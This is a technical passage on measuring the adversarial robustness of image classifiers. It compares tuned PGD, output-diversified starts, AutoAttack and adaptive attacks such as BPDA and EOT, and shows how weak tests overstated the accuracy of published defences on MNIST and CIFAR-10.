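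MultiTargeted, an attack by Gowal and colleagues, took first place on both networks in 2019. It aims each run at one wrong class, and on linear classifiers it always succeeds if an error exists. The entry combined these runs with others that used the ordinary margin loss. On MNIST it needed the other runs to take first place, because the class-by-class runs alone left accuracy at 88.43%, one image more than the interval attack's 88.42%. The combination lowered it to 88.36%. On CIFAR-10 adding the other runs lowered accuracy only from 44.05% to 44.03%.

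Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks*, changed only the starting points. Adversarial training teaches a network to give nearly the same output when the pixels change slightly, so random noise produces starting images that look almost identical to the network. Their method first draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class. Starting from a random point in the ball, it then takes a few steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits,

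$$\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \; \sum_{i=1}^{C} w_i\, z_i(x')$$

and runs PGD from the result. Two such steps of size ε are usually enough. Each restart draws new weights, so the runs begin from images on which the network's outputs differ.

On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the logits of two starting images was 0.376 with random noise and 6.406 with this method. The average cosine similarity between the gradients at two starts fell from 0.900 to 0.672. When PGD attacked the MadryLab CIFAR-10 network with 20 steps and 20 restarts, the network's accuracy was 46.03% with ordinary starts and 44.32% with the new ones. On MNIST, switching to the new starts lowered accuracy by only 0.25 points.

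Tashiro and colleagues suggest that their method helps more on CIFAR-10 because robust CIFAR-10 networks are less linear than MNIST ones, but Gowal and colleagues measured the opposite. Near-linearity explains the result better, because ordinary restarts follow much the same path in a nearly linear network, so a method that spreads out the starting points helps more there.

### How far ordinary PGD could go

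Most of the new attacks beat an untuned version of PGD, so their results don't show that PGD is outdated. Gowal and colleagues kept the organisers' 100 steps and 50 restarts on MNIST but tuned the optimiser, the step size and the loss, which lowered the network's accuracy from 89.62% to 89.03%. Their much larger test, with 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts, lowered it to 88.21%, below every entry in the table at the time, including their own.

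| Attack | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, organisers' settings, one run | 92.52% | 47.04% |
| PGD, default settings, with restarts | 89.62% | 45.21% |
| Distributionally adversarial attack | 88.79% | 44.71% |
| Interval attack | 88.42% | |
| MultiTargeted, with margin-loss runs | 88.36% | 44.03% |
| PGD, tuned, with many restarts | 88.21% | 44.51% |
| PGD from output-diversified starts, tuned | 88.13% | 43.99% |
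| Guided Local Attack | 88.00% | |

On MNIST, ordinary PGD could therefore account for 4.31 of the 4.52 points between the single run and the last leader, so the gap came far more from the settings than from the algorithm. Tuning also explains much of the advantage of the distributionally adversarial attack, which beat untuned PGD by 0.70 points with 200 steps and 50 restarts. Tuned PGD came within 0.24 points of it with half the steps.

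The larger test could take 360 times as many steps per image as the organisers' attack with restarts. On CIFAR-10, a better search helped more than a large amount of computation. Tuned PGD with 1,000 steps and 180 restarts left the model with 44.51% accuracy. Output-diversified starts lowered accuracy further with 440 steps per image and almost no tuning. The tuned version reached 43.99% with 3,200 steps per image, less than a fiftieth of the computation that MultiTargeted used to reach 44.03%.

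Gowal and colleagues also pooled the results of their attacks, which gave an accuracy of 88.18% on MNIST, only three images below tuned PGD alone. Guided Local Attack later broke at least 18 more images, so the small gain from pooling was not reliable evidence that few errors remained. Strong attacks from the same family can produce similar results because they miss the same errors.

### The TRADES tables

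Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who developed the TRADES training method, set up similar tables for two of their own networks. They published the weights, so there was no black-box phase, and entrants ran the checking script themselves. The budget is 0.3 for MNIST and 0.031 for CIFAR-10. The attacks listed as "FGSM-20" and "FGSM-1,000" are actually PGD attacks with 20 and 1,000 steps.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 network | MNIST network |
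|---|---|---|
| None | 84.92% | 99.48% |
| PGD, 20 steps (CIFAR-10) or 40 steps (MNIST) | 56.61% | 96.07% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% | 95.60% |
| ITA | 53.85% | 92.46% |
| FAB | 53.44% | 93.33% |
| MultiTargeted | 53.07% | |
| PGD from output-diversified starts | 53.01% | |
| Square Attack | | 92.58% |
| EWR-PGD | 52.92% | 92.47% |

On CIFAR-10, increasing PGD from 20 steps to 1,000 fooled the network on 18 more images, and the best attack in the table fooled it on another 351. A tester who stopped when extra steps no longer helped would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by at least 3.5 points. The tester could have avoided most of that error with the same amount of computation. Gowal and colleagues tuned PGD and divided 1,000 steps into 20 runs of 50, which lowered the measured accuracy to 54.05%, 2.38 points below the result of the single long run.

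The best attack lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by 3.61 points more than 40-step PGD did, and running PGD for more steps accounts for only 0.47 of those points. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 92.58%, about three points lower than 1,000-step PGD did. This suggests that following this network's gradients is a poor way to find its errors.

An attack's rank in one table is a poor guide to its rank in another. Hong Lei submitted ITA to both tables on 27 August 2021, and it ranks first on the MNIST network and eighth on the CIFAR-10 network. This fits the suspicion of Croce and colleagues that some attacks had overfitted to popular models.

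### The 2021 competition over many defences

Researchers at Tsinghua University and Alibaba organised a competition in 2021 that tested each attack on many networks to prevent this kind of overfitting. More than 1,600 teams took part. *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results.

Teams submitted code instead of images. In the first stage, the organisers ran it on 15 defences known to the teams, 13 for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet. The best 100 teams advanced to a second stage, with 15 secret defences divided in the same way. The best 20 then competed on the same secret defences with 10,000 test images per data set instead of 1,000. All the defences used adversarial training, so the competition did not test attacks on networks with random outputs or no usable gradient.

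The rules also limited an attack to an average of fewer than 100 backward passes and 200 forward passes per image, and a submission had to finish within three hours on one graphics processor. The score was the percentage of images misclassified, averaged over the defences.

The top six teams finished between 50.887 and 51.104, a range of 0.217 points. The fourth-placed team recorded its first-stage score after each improvement to its attack.

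| Attack | First-stage score |
|---|---|
| PGD | 46.18 |
| PGD from output-diversified starts | 51.76 |
| The same, aimed at each wrong class in turn | 52.09 |
| The same, with momentum | 52.23 |
| The same, with starts based on real images | 52.40 |

Momentum adds a running average of past gradients to each step. In the last row, the team replaced the random weights with the logits of another randomly chosen image. Better starting points raised the score by 5.58 points, and the other three changes together raised it by 0.64. The 5.58-point gain is an average over 15 defences and may partly come from a few weak ones. One of them, feature scattering, lost 17 points when Tashiro and colleagues switched PGD to output-diversified starts, and a loss of that size would alone raise the average score by 1.1.

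Five of the six leading teams used these starts or a variant of them, and all six reduced the step size during a run. Most also moved computation away from images they had already broken. The team in third place estimated that about 50% of images were easy to break and about 40% almost impossible, so the remaining 10% decided the ranking. To avoid wasting steps on the almost impossible images, it first attacked every image with twice the permitted budget and gave up on those that survived. The winning team also abandoned images whose loss stayed low. These shortcuts make sense when computation is tightly limited, but a tester with more of it has no reason to stop early on an image that might still break.

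### Running the same attack on several defences

The tables for single networks show that the usual PGD attack overstated the robust accuracy of the four MadryLab and TRADES networks by at least 3.05 to 4.52 points, depending on the network. The ranking of defences depends on how much this overstatement differs between them.

For the two CIFAR-10 networks the difference is small. One 20-step PGD run puts the TRADES network 9.57 points ahead of the MadryLab one. MultiTargeted puts it 9.04 points ahead, and output-diversified starts 9.02. The order is almost certainly right, even though both networks looked more robust under the default attack than they were. (The slightly smaller TRADES budget could explain only a small part of the lead.)

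Other defences differ much more. Tashiro and colleagues attacked six CIFAR-10 networks with 20-step PGD, using a single run, 20 ordinary restarts, and 20 output-diversified restarts. They took four networks from earlier studies and trained the last two in the table themselves.

| Defence | 1 run | 20 ordinary restarts | 20 diversified restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised adversarial training | 62.63% | 61.93% | 57.43% |
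| Training with extra unlabelled images | 61.17% | 60.77% | 59.93% |
| Feature scattering | 59.69% | 56.49% | 39.52% |
| Metric learning | 50.57% | 49.91% | 47.64% |
| YOPO, a faster form of adversarial training | 47.70% | 47.07% | 45.09% |
| "Free" adversarial training | 47.19% | 46.39% | 44.20% |

Ordinary restarts lower every model's accuracy but leave the ranking unchanged. With diversified restarts, the second defence overtakes the first, and feature scattering falls from third place to last. There was already some sign of feature scattering's weakness under ordinary restarts, which lowered its accuracy by 3.20 points, four times as much as any other model's. The leader lost only 0.70 points under ordinary restarts, which was almost no sign that it would lose another 4.50 under diversified ones.

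## AutoAttack and the re-testing of published defences

A ranking of defences is hard to trust if each model's accuracy comes from a different attack, and no single step size and loss suits every model. Croce and Hein addressed both problems in 2020 with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings, and ran it on dozens of published defences. Two of the four use Auto-PGD, a new version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

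### Auto-PGD

The only setting the user chooses in Auto-PGD is the number of steps, N. The attack starts with very large steps that search the whole ball, and it shortens them when progress stalls.

The first step size η is 2ε, the full width of the ball. Each update starts with an ordinary PGD step to a provisional point z. The attack then moves three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of its previous move:

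$$z^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla L(x^{(k)})\big)$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = P\big(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\big)$$

Here P is the projection onto the ball and the valid pixel range. The last term is momentum, which keeps the early, large steps from changing direction too abruptly. Plain sign steps of 2ε would try only the corners of the ball, but going just part of the way to z lets the attack try points inside it as well. (The very first step has no previous move to add, so it goes all the way to z.)

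At a series of checkpoints, the program decides whether to halve the step size. The first comes after 22% of the run. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, but never shorter than 6% of the run. In a run of 100 steps, this puts the checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The program halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
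- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

The 75% rule detects the two-point loops that can trap ordinary PGD, because such a loop raises the loss on at most every other step. A longer loop could pass that test by raising the loss on four steps out of five, but the other condition would detect it because the loop would never improve on the highest loss.

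After halving the step size, the attack returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. If it halves the step size at every checkpoint, a 100-step run ends with steps of ε/128. The checkpoints depend on the number of steps, N, so a longer run explores for longer. On the robust networks of Mądry and colleagues and the TRADES networks, longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first but ended at a higher value. PGD with a fixed step size levelled off at a lower loss for all seven step sizes tested.

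Croce and Hein then compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, each with and without momentum, and every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. The fixed-step column in the table gives accuracy under PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, the version that was most often the strongest.

| Loss | Fixed-step PGD, average accuracy | Auto-PGD, average accuracy | Models on which Auto-PGD beat all six |
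|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| Difference of logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

Beating all six versions of PGD is a demanding standard, because a tester normally has to pick one without knowing which will do best. Even so, the automatic step size gains only 0.84 to 1.94 points on average. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to the ratio lowered Auto-PGD's average by 5.47 points.

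On most of the models where Auto-PGD did worse than PGD with a fixed step size, the best fixed step was 2ε. On feature scattering, for example, PGD with cross-entropy left 67.38% accuracy with steps of ε/10 and 57.31% with steps of 2ε, while Auto-PGD left 62.03%. Croce and Hein suggest that these defences distort the loss so much that a gradient search with small steps fails, and that huge steps work better because they amount to an informed random search. On most other models, 2ε was a poor choice. For the network trained with "free" adversarial training, it left 48.83% accuracy, compared with 43.30% for Auto-PGD.

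### Why large logits defeat cross-entropy

The cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its probability. When the network is extremely confident in the right answer, the computer can round all these probabilities to zero. The gradient is then zero, and the attack doesn't change the pixels.

Suppose the right class has a logit of 10 and two wrong classes have logits of 8 and 3. The stronger wrong class then has a probability of about 0.12, which gives PGD a usable gradient. Multiplying all three logits by 100 doesn't change the network's decisions, but it reduces that probability to about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. Networks usually run in single-precision arithmetic, whose smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to zero.

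This happens on published defences, such as the CIFAR-10 network of Atzmon and colleagues. All six versions of PGD and Auto-PGD left its accuracy at exactly 78.94% when they used the cross-entropy loss, whatever their step size. The same attacks left it between 40% and 43% when they used the margin loss.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* describes a similar failure on a network by Pang and colleagues, which had a published robust accuracy of 31.4%. Its accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy was 90.2%. Dividing the logits by a million, which again does not change the network's decisions, reduced this to 12.9%, and increasing the step size from ε/10 to ε/2 reduced it to 2.5%.

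The difference of logits ratio avoids the problem because it divides the margin loss by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so any common factor cancels. In the example, the ratio is −2/7, or about −0.29, before and after the logits are multiplied by 100. It lies between −1 and 0 while the network is correct and becomes positive when the network is wrong. The margin loss also has a usable gradient at ordinary scales, but it grows with the logits, so extreme scaling could in principle make its gradient unusable too. In the comparison on 43 models, attacks using the margin loss left a model with up to 21 percentage points more accuracy than attacks using the ratio, and never outperformed them by more than 5 points.

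AutoAttack uses a version of the ratio that aims at one chosen wrong class t:

$$L_{\text{targeted}} = -\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})}$$

Here z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. The denominator has to change because the target may be the class with the third-largest logit. With the original denominator, the loss on a correctly classified image would then stay at −1 for nearby inputs, so its gradient would be zero.

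### FAB and Square Attack

The fast adaptive boundary attack, or FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and AutoAttack counts a success if that perturbation fits within the budget. At each step, FAB replaces the logits with their linear approximation at the current image. The boundary between the right class y and a wrong class t then becomes flat, and its ℓ∞ distance from the current image is

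$$\frac{z_y - z_t}{\sum_i \left|\,\partial (z_t - z_y)/\partial x_i\,\right|}$$

if one ignores the limits on valid pixel values. FAB finds the nearest point on this boundary to the current image and the nearest point to the original, and moves to a weighted average of the two, going slightly too far so as to cross the boundary. Whenever the network misclassifies the result, FAB moves it a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continues, so later errors tend to lie closer. It has no step size to tune, and multiplying the logits by a constant changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally. On the network by Pang and colleagues, it left 0.3% accuracy without any rescaling.

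*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a random search that uses only the network's class scores, without gradients. It starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raised or lowered by ε at random. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, raises or lowers the whole square by ε relative to the original image, and keeps the change only if the margin loss rises. For colour images, it picks the direction separately for each channel. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, from 25 pixels on a side to 3 for a 28-by-28 MNIST image under AutoAttack's settings.

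The square shape matters because convolutional networks process an image through small square filters, and a square patch fully contains more filter positions than any other patch of the same area. On an ordinary ImageNet network, Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries per successful attack. A version that changed the same number of scattered pixels, each in its own random direction, needed 401.

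### Combining the four attacks

Since August 2020, the standard version of AutoAttack has run four attacks in this order:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, one run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted ratio, 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes.
3. Targeted FAB, 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, one run of up to 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds, and it runs each attack only on images that the earlier ones failed to break. Testing an image that survives all four takes about 7,800 forward passes and 1,900 backward passes, compared with about 20 of each for a 20-step PGD run.

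Earlier versions of AutoAttack used Auto-PGD with the untargeted ratio and untargeted FAB, with five restarts each. Croce and Hein switched to targeted versions because, outside MNIST, aiming at one class at a time lowered accuracy further on 35 of 36 models for Auto-PGD and on 29 of 32 for FAB, sometimes by more than 12 points. On MNIST, untargeted Auto-PGD did better on six of nine models. Gowal and colleagues likewise found that their own class-by-class attack helped on CIFAR-10 but not on the less linear MNIST network.

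The public log of an evaluation of a CIFAR-10 network by Peng and colleagues shows how much each stage contributed. The network classified 93.27% of the unaltered test images correctly.

| Stage | Images attacked | Images broken | Accuracy afterwards | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 9,327 | 1,937 | 73.90% | 0.5 hours |
| Auto-PGD, targeted ratio | 7,390 | 282 | 71.08% | 3.5 hours |
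| FAB, targeted | 7,108 | 1 | 71.07% | 6.3 hours |
| Square Attack | 7,107 | 0 | 71.07% | 13.2 hours |

The last two stages took 83% of the time and broke only one more image. They would have broken many more if they had gone first, so the log shows only that they added almost nothing to the earlier stages on this network. They add more on other networks. One CIFAR-10 network by Wang and Zhang kept 29.73% accuracy under targeted Auto-PGD and 29.10% under targeted FAB, but only 26.93% under the full set, because the attacks didn't all break the same images.

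Some researchers drop AutoAttack's slow stages. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, uses fewer steps, and reports accuracies about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. The paper argues that comparisons between models remain fair because all are tested with the same shortened attack, but this is true only if the attack overstates every model's robustness by about the same amount.

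Software errors can matter far more. *AttackBench* (2024), which compares different programs for the same attacks, ran the original Auto-PGD code on one CIFAR-10 network and broke 100% of the images. The version in the Torchattacks library broke 5.2%. It made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it cannot have searched for adversarial changes, and the 5.2% were probably images that the network misclassifies without an attack.

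AutoAttack remains the standard test for RobustBench, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, criticise its fixed design because it does not show how far its result is from the best that known attacks could achieve, and because a tester with more computation has no standard way to use it. They assembled sets of attacks to fit a chosen amount of computation. Judged over a range of perturbation sizes, these sets matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 models under ℓ∞ perturbations.

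### The re-test of 49 published models

Croce and Hein applied the same AutoAttack settings to 49 deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same image. Of these, 43 were trained for ℓ∞ robustness and six for ℓ2. For 48 of the 49, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight.

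The exception was a CIFAR-10 network by Qin and colleagues, with a robust accuracy of 52.81% in the original paper and 52.84% under AutoAttack. The original test used a variant of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, or up to 36,000 steps per image. AutoAttack came within three images of that result with far less computation.

The comparison is limited because a few of the published figures come from only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain some models from released code. Several research groups did not reply to requests for their models or could not supply them, so the 49 are not a random sample of published defences.

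The results for the four attacks separately show where the original tests had gone wrong.

| Attack used alone | Models with less accuracy than published | Largest gap to the best of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted ratio | 45 of 49 | 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 89 points |

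(Croce and Hein give 70 points as the largest gap for Square Attack, but one small-budget CIFAR-10 network in their appendix kept 88.55% under Square Attack and 0.01% under targeted Auto-PGD.)

A well-tuned PGD search using cross-entropy found a lower accuracy than the published one for fewer than half of the models, but using the targeted ratio loss it did so for nearly all of them. PGD with a suitable loss was therefore enough to expose most of the original overestimates. The other attacks matter in the rare cases where gradients are useless. One example is the k-Winners-Take-All network, whose output has jumps. FAB broke none of the images that the network classified correctly, while Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.44%, about 12 points lower than the best gradient attack did.

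Croce and Hein also tested defences with a random component, which can give different answers for the same image. When attacking these defences, they averaged the gradient over 20 passes at each step. Accuracy under AutoAttack was again lower than published in all nine tests, by more than 10 percentage points in seven. One classifier's accuracy was 9.92%, compared with a published 47.6%.

### How the CIFAR-10 ranking changed

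The drops on CIFAR-10 ranged from almost nothing to 40 points, which changed the ranking. The table lists the eight networks with the highest published figures among the 25 tested at 8/255, followed by the network of Mądry and colleagues.

| Defence | Published | Rank | AutoAttack | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 1 | 36.45% | 17 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, network A | 66.9% | 2 | 26.93% | 22 |
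| Training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 3 | 59.53% | 1 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 4 | 36.64% | 16 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, network B | 58.6% | 5 | 29.35% | 21 |
| Adversarial training with early stopping | 58% | 6 | 53.42% | 4 |
| Adversarial pre-training | 57.4% | 7 | 54.92% | 3 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.23% | 8 | 34.22% | 19 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 17 | 44.04% | 10 |

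Sixteen networks had higher published figures than the one by Mądry and colleagues, but seven of them turned out to be less robust. A researcher who trusted the published figures would have seen steady progress since 2017 and picked the wrong methods to build on.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then without ties

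$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For the 25 CIFAR-10 networks, the squared differences add up to 1,604 and ρ is 0.38. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the five networks in the table that lost more than 20 points. Without them, ρ for the other 20 is 0.94. The published order was fairly reliable for most models but badly wrong about several apparent leaders. Sorting by published accuracy tends to produce this pattern, because an unusually weak test pushes a model towards the top.

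A simple comparison of two attacks would have exposed all five. Each kept between 21 and 40 percentage points more accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy than under targeted Auto-PGD. For the other three networks among the top eight, the difference was at most 3.6 points.

The accuracies published in later papers matched AutoAttack's much more often. Croce and Hein's documentation for the software eventually listed 44 CIFAR-10 networks, and for 13 of them the published figure is within 0.06 points of AutoAttack's. Twelve of the 13 come from papers dated 2020. Researchers had probably begun to report AutoAttack's own results, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Large overestimates still appeared. A network by Jin and Rinard had a published accuracy of 71.22%, which would have put it first in the list, but AutoAttack reduced it to 1.35%.

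### How the MNIST ranking changed

The nine MNIST models, all tested with a budget of 0.3, show smaller changes. The table names each model after the researchers who trained it or, for TRADES, after the training method.

| Network | Published | Rank | AutoAttack | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 97.35% | 1 | 90.85% | 5 | 16 |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues, certified | 96.38% | 2 | 93.96% | 1 | 1 |
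| TRADES | 95.60% | 3 | 92.81% | 3 | 0 |
| Jang and colleagues | 94.61% | 4 | 87.99% | 7 | 9 |
| Gowal and colleagues, certified | 93.88% | 5 | 92.83% | 2 | 9 |
| Ding and colleagues | 92.59% | 6 | 91.40% | 4 | 4 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 89.62% | 7 | 88.50% | 6 | 1 |
| Wong and colleagues | 88.77% | 8 | 82.93% | 8 | 0 |
| Taghanaki and colleagues | 64.25% | 9 | 0.00% | 9 | 0 |

In each row, the two accuracies differ by exactly the reduction that Croce and Hein report. (The software's documentation gives 93.78% instead of 93.88% for the certified network of Gowal and colleagues, which leaves its rank unchanged.) The squared differences add up to 40, so

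$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 40}{9 \times 80} = 0.67$$

The nine models form 36 pairs, and AutoAttack reverses the published order of 8 of them. Seven of the reversed pairs involve the networks of Atzmon and colleagues and of Jang and colleagues, which lost 6.50 and 6.62 points respectively. The published leader fell to fifth place, and the network of Jang and colleagues went from 4.99 points ahead of the network of Mądry and colleagues to 0.51 points behind it. The eighth pair is TRADES and the certified network of Gowal and colleagues, which are effectively tied because they differ by only two images under AutoAttack.

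### Why a search without gradients is strongest on MNIST

Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight of the nine MNIST networks and tied with targeted Auto-PGD on the ninth, where both reduced accuracy to zero. On those eight, it reduced accuracy by 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points more than the best gradient attack did. On each of the nine networks, the other three attacks together succeeded on at most 16 images that Square Attack had missed. It was never the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

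Thresholding is a likely cause of the difference. The first layer of the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained does not respond to changes in a pixel until they cross a threshold. Where a ReLU outputs zero before and after a small change, its gradient is also zero, so it provides no useful direction for a sign step. Square Attack moves a patch of pixels from one end of their range to the other and then checks whether the loss rose, so it can cross a threshold that the gradient does not reveal.

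Tests of models with known gradient masking support this explanation. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the MNIST network with logit squeezing. Its accuracy was 70.6% under a single ordinary PGD run and 5.0% under a much stronger PGD attack with 10,000 restarts, which could take two million gradient steps per image. A single run of Square Attack with up to 20,000 queries reduced accuracy to 2.6%. They also attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with perturbations limited to a Euclidean length of 2.5, a threat it had not been trained against. Accuracy was 36.0% after 100 restarts of PGD and 2.4% after one run of Square Attack.

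Square Attack could use more computation than AutoAttack's gradient attacks, with up to 5,000 passes through the network per image compared with 1,800 for targeted Auto-PGD. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, Gowal and colleagues' 1,800 restarts of tuned PGD left 88.21% accuracy, compared with 88.56% for AutoAttack's single run of Square Attack and 88.25% for 50 longer Square Attack runs. Given enough runs, gradient searches can therefore find about as many of this network's errors as random search, but any one run has a small chance of finding some of them.

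That chance differs between networks, so PGD can rank MNIST models in the wrong order. The TRADES network's accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and five restarts was only 0.33 points higher than under AutoAttack. The gap was 0.90 points for the network of Mądry and colleagues, 4.46 for that of Jang and colleagues, and 7.94 for that of Atzmon and colleagues.

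## Attacks built for one particular defence

AutoAttack runs the same four searches on every model, so a defence whose design defeats all four will look more robust than it is. To build an adaptive attack, an evaluator reads the defence's paper and code, works out why the usual search fails, and changes the attack to get around the problem. The accuracy measured under the new attack is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

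### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

Most of this work consists of getting around gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design, as opposed to masking that a network learns during training. They describe three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative (such as rounding) or is numerically unstable.
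- Stochastic gradients change from one pass to the next, because the defence transforms the image or the network at random. A gradient from a single pass is then a poor guide.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that feed the output of one network evaluation into the next many times over. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all these stages. A hundred factors of 0.5, for example, give a product of about 10⁻³⁰.

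Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with the first form. Suppose a defence cleans the image with a function g before passing it to an ordinary classifier f. If g rounds the pixels, its derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot move. But g(x) is close to x, so the attacker can run the real g on the forward pass and treat it as the identity function on the backward pass:

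$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The same method works for a step inside the network, if the attacker can find a smooth function that resembles it. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations. But the forward pass must still use the original step. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth substitute on both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

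For random defences, the remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which attacks the average output. If t is a random transformation, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_t\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

At each PGD step, the attacker runs the defence n times and averages the gradients, which takes n times as much computation. Ten passes were enough against a defence that randomly switches off units in the network.

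BPDA sometimes works against vanishing gradients too. The attacker can also search over a different variable z, chosen so that the image x = h(z) passes unchanged through the stage that causes them.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested all nine defences presented at the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within each original paper's perturbation limits. The table shows some of the results at a limit of 0.031.

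| Defence | Data | Remedy | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. These digits jump between zero and one as the pixel value changes, so Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp for the backward pass. In the same study, adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy under attack, more than adversarial training combined with the encoding, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. The network with the encoding had been trained against an attack that could not find good adversarial examples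 through it, so it never learned to resist stronger ones.

The paper that proposed random resizing had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible", but EOT, which is such an attack, worked on every image. The two defences without obfuscated gradients were adversarial training and a variant of it, and the new attacks did not lower the robust accuracy that either paper had claimed.

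### Thirteen defences that had mostly been tested adaptively

By 2020 the designers of nearly every new defence had tested it with an adaptive attack of their own. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences, using only known techniques. The designers of twelve of these defences confirmed that the attacks worked. The thirteen were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate the failure rate among published defences.

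Many of the original tests failed because designers copied an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others failed because the attack had several loss terms, which are hard to maximize together. In one defence with four such terms, only one had much influence on the classification, and an attack on that term alone did better. Tramèr and colleagues kept each attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent and added complications only when the simple version failed.

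Tramèr and colleagues also found losses that were not "consistent", meaning that a higher loss did not always bring the attacker closer to success. One defence, The Odds are Odd, rejects an image if random noise changes its logits in an unusual way. PGD with cross-entropy fools the classifier but produces abnormally confident predictions, which the detector flags, so maximizing this loss further doesn't help. They instead searched for a perturbation that made the image's logits match those of an ordinary image from another class. With EOT added, the attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector detected none of the perturbed images.

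Some defences could be largely broken by running PGD with better settings. One ensemble defence had 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when its designers ran PGD for ten steps of ε/10 with a budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 250 reduced it to 10%, and running the attack three times per image reduced it to 7%, so 41 of the 48 points came from badly chosen PGD settings. A different attack, which did not exist when the defence appeared, then fooled the model on the remaining images.

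Some defences kept some accuracy under attack. Mixup inference averages the network's predictions over random blends of the image with others. Its strongest version, which included adversarial training, fell from 57% to 43.9% accuracy when Tramèr and colleagues applied EOT. The same adversarially trained network had 42.5% without the blending, so nearly all the robustness came from adversarial training.

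### k-Winners-Take-All

k-Winners-Take-All hides its gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero:

$$\varphi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest outputs} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

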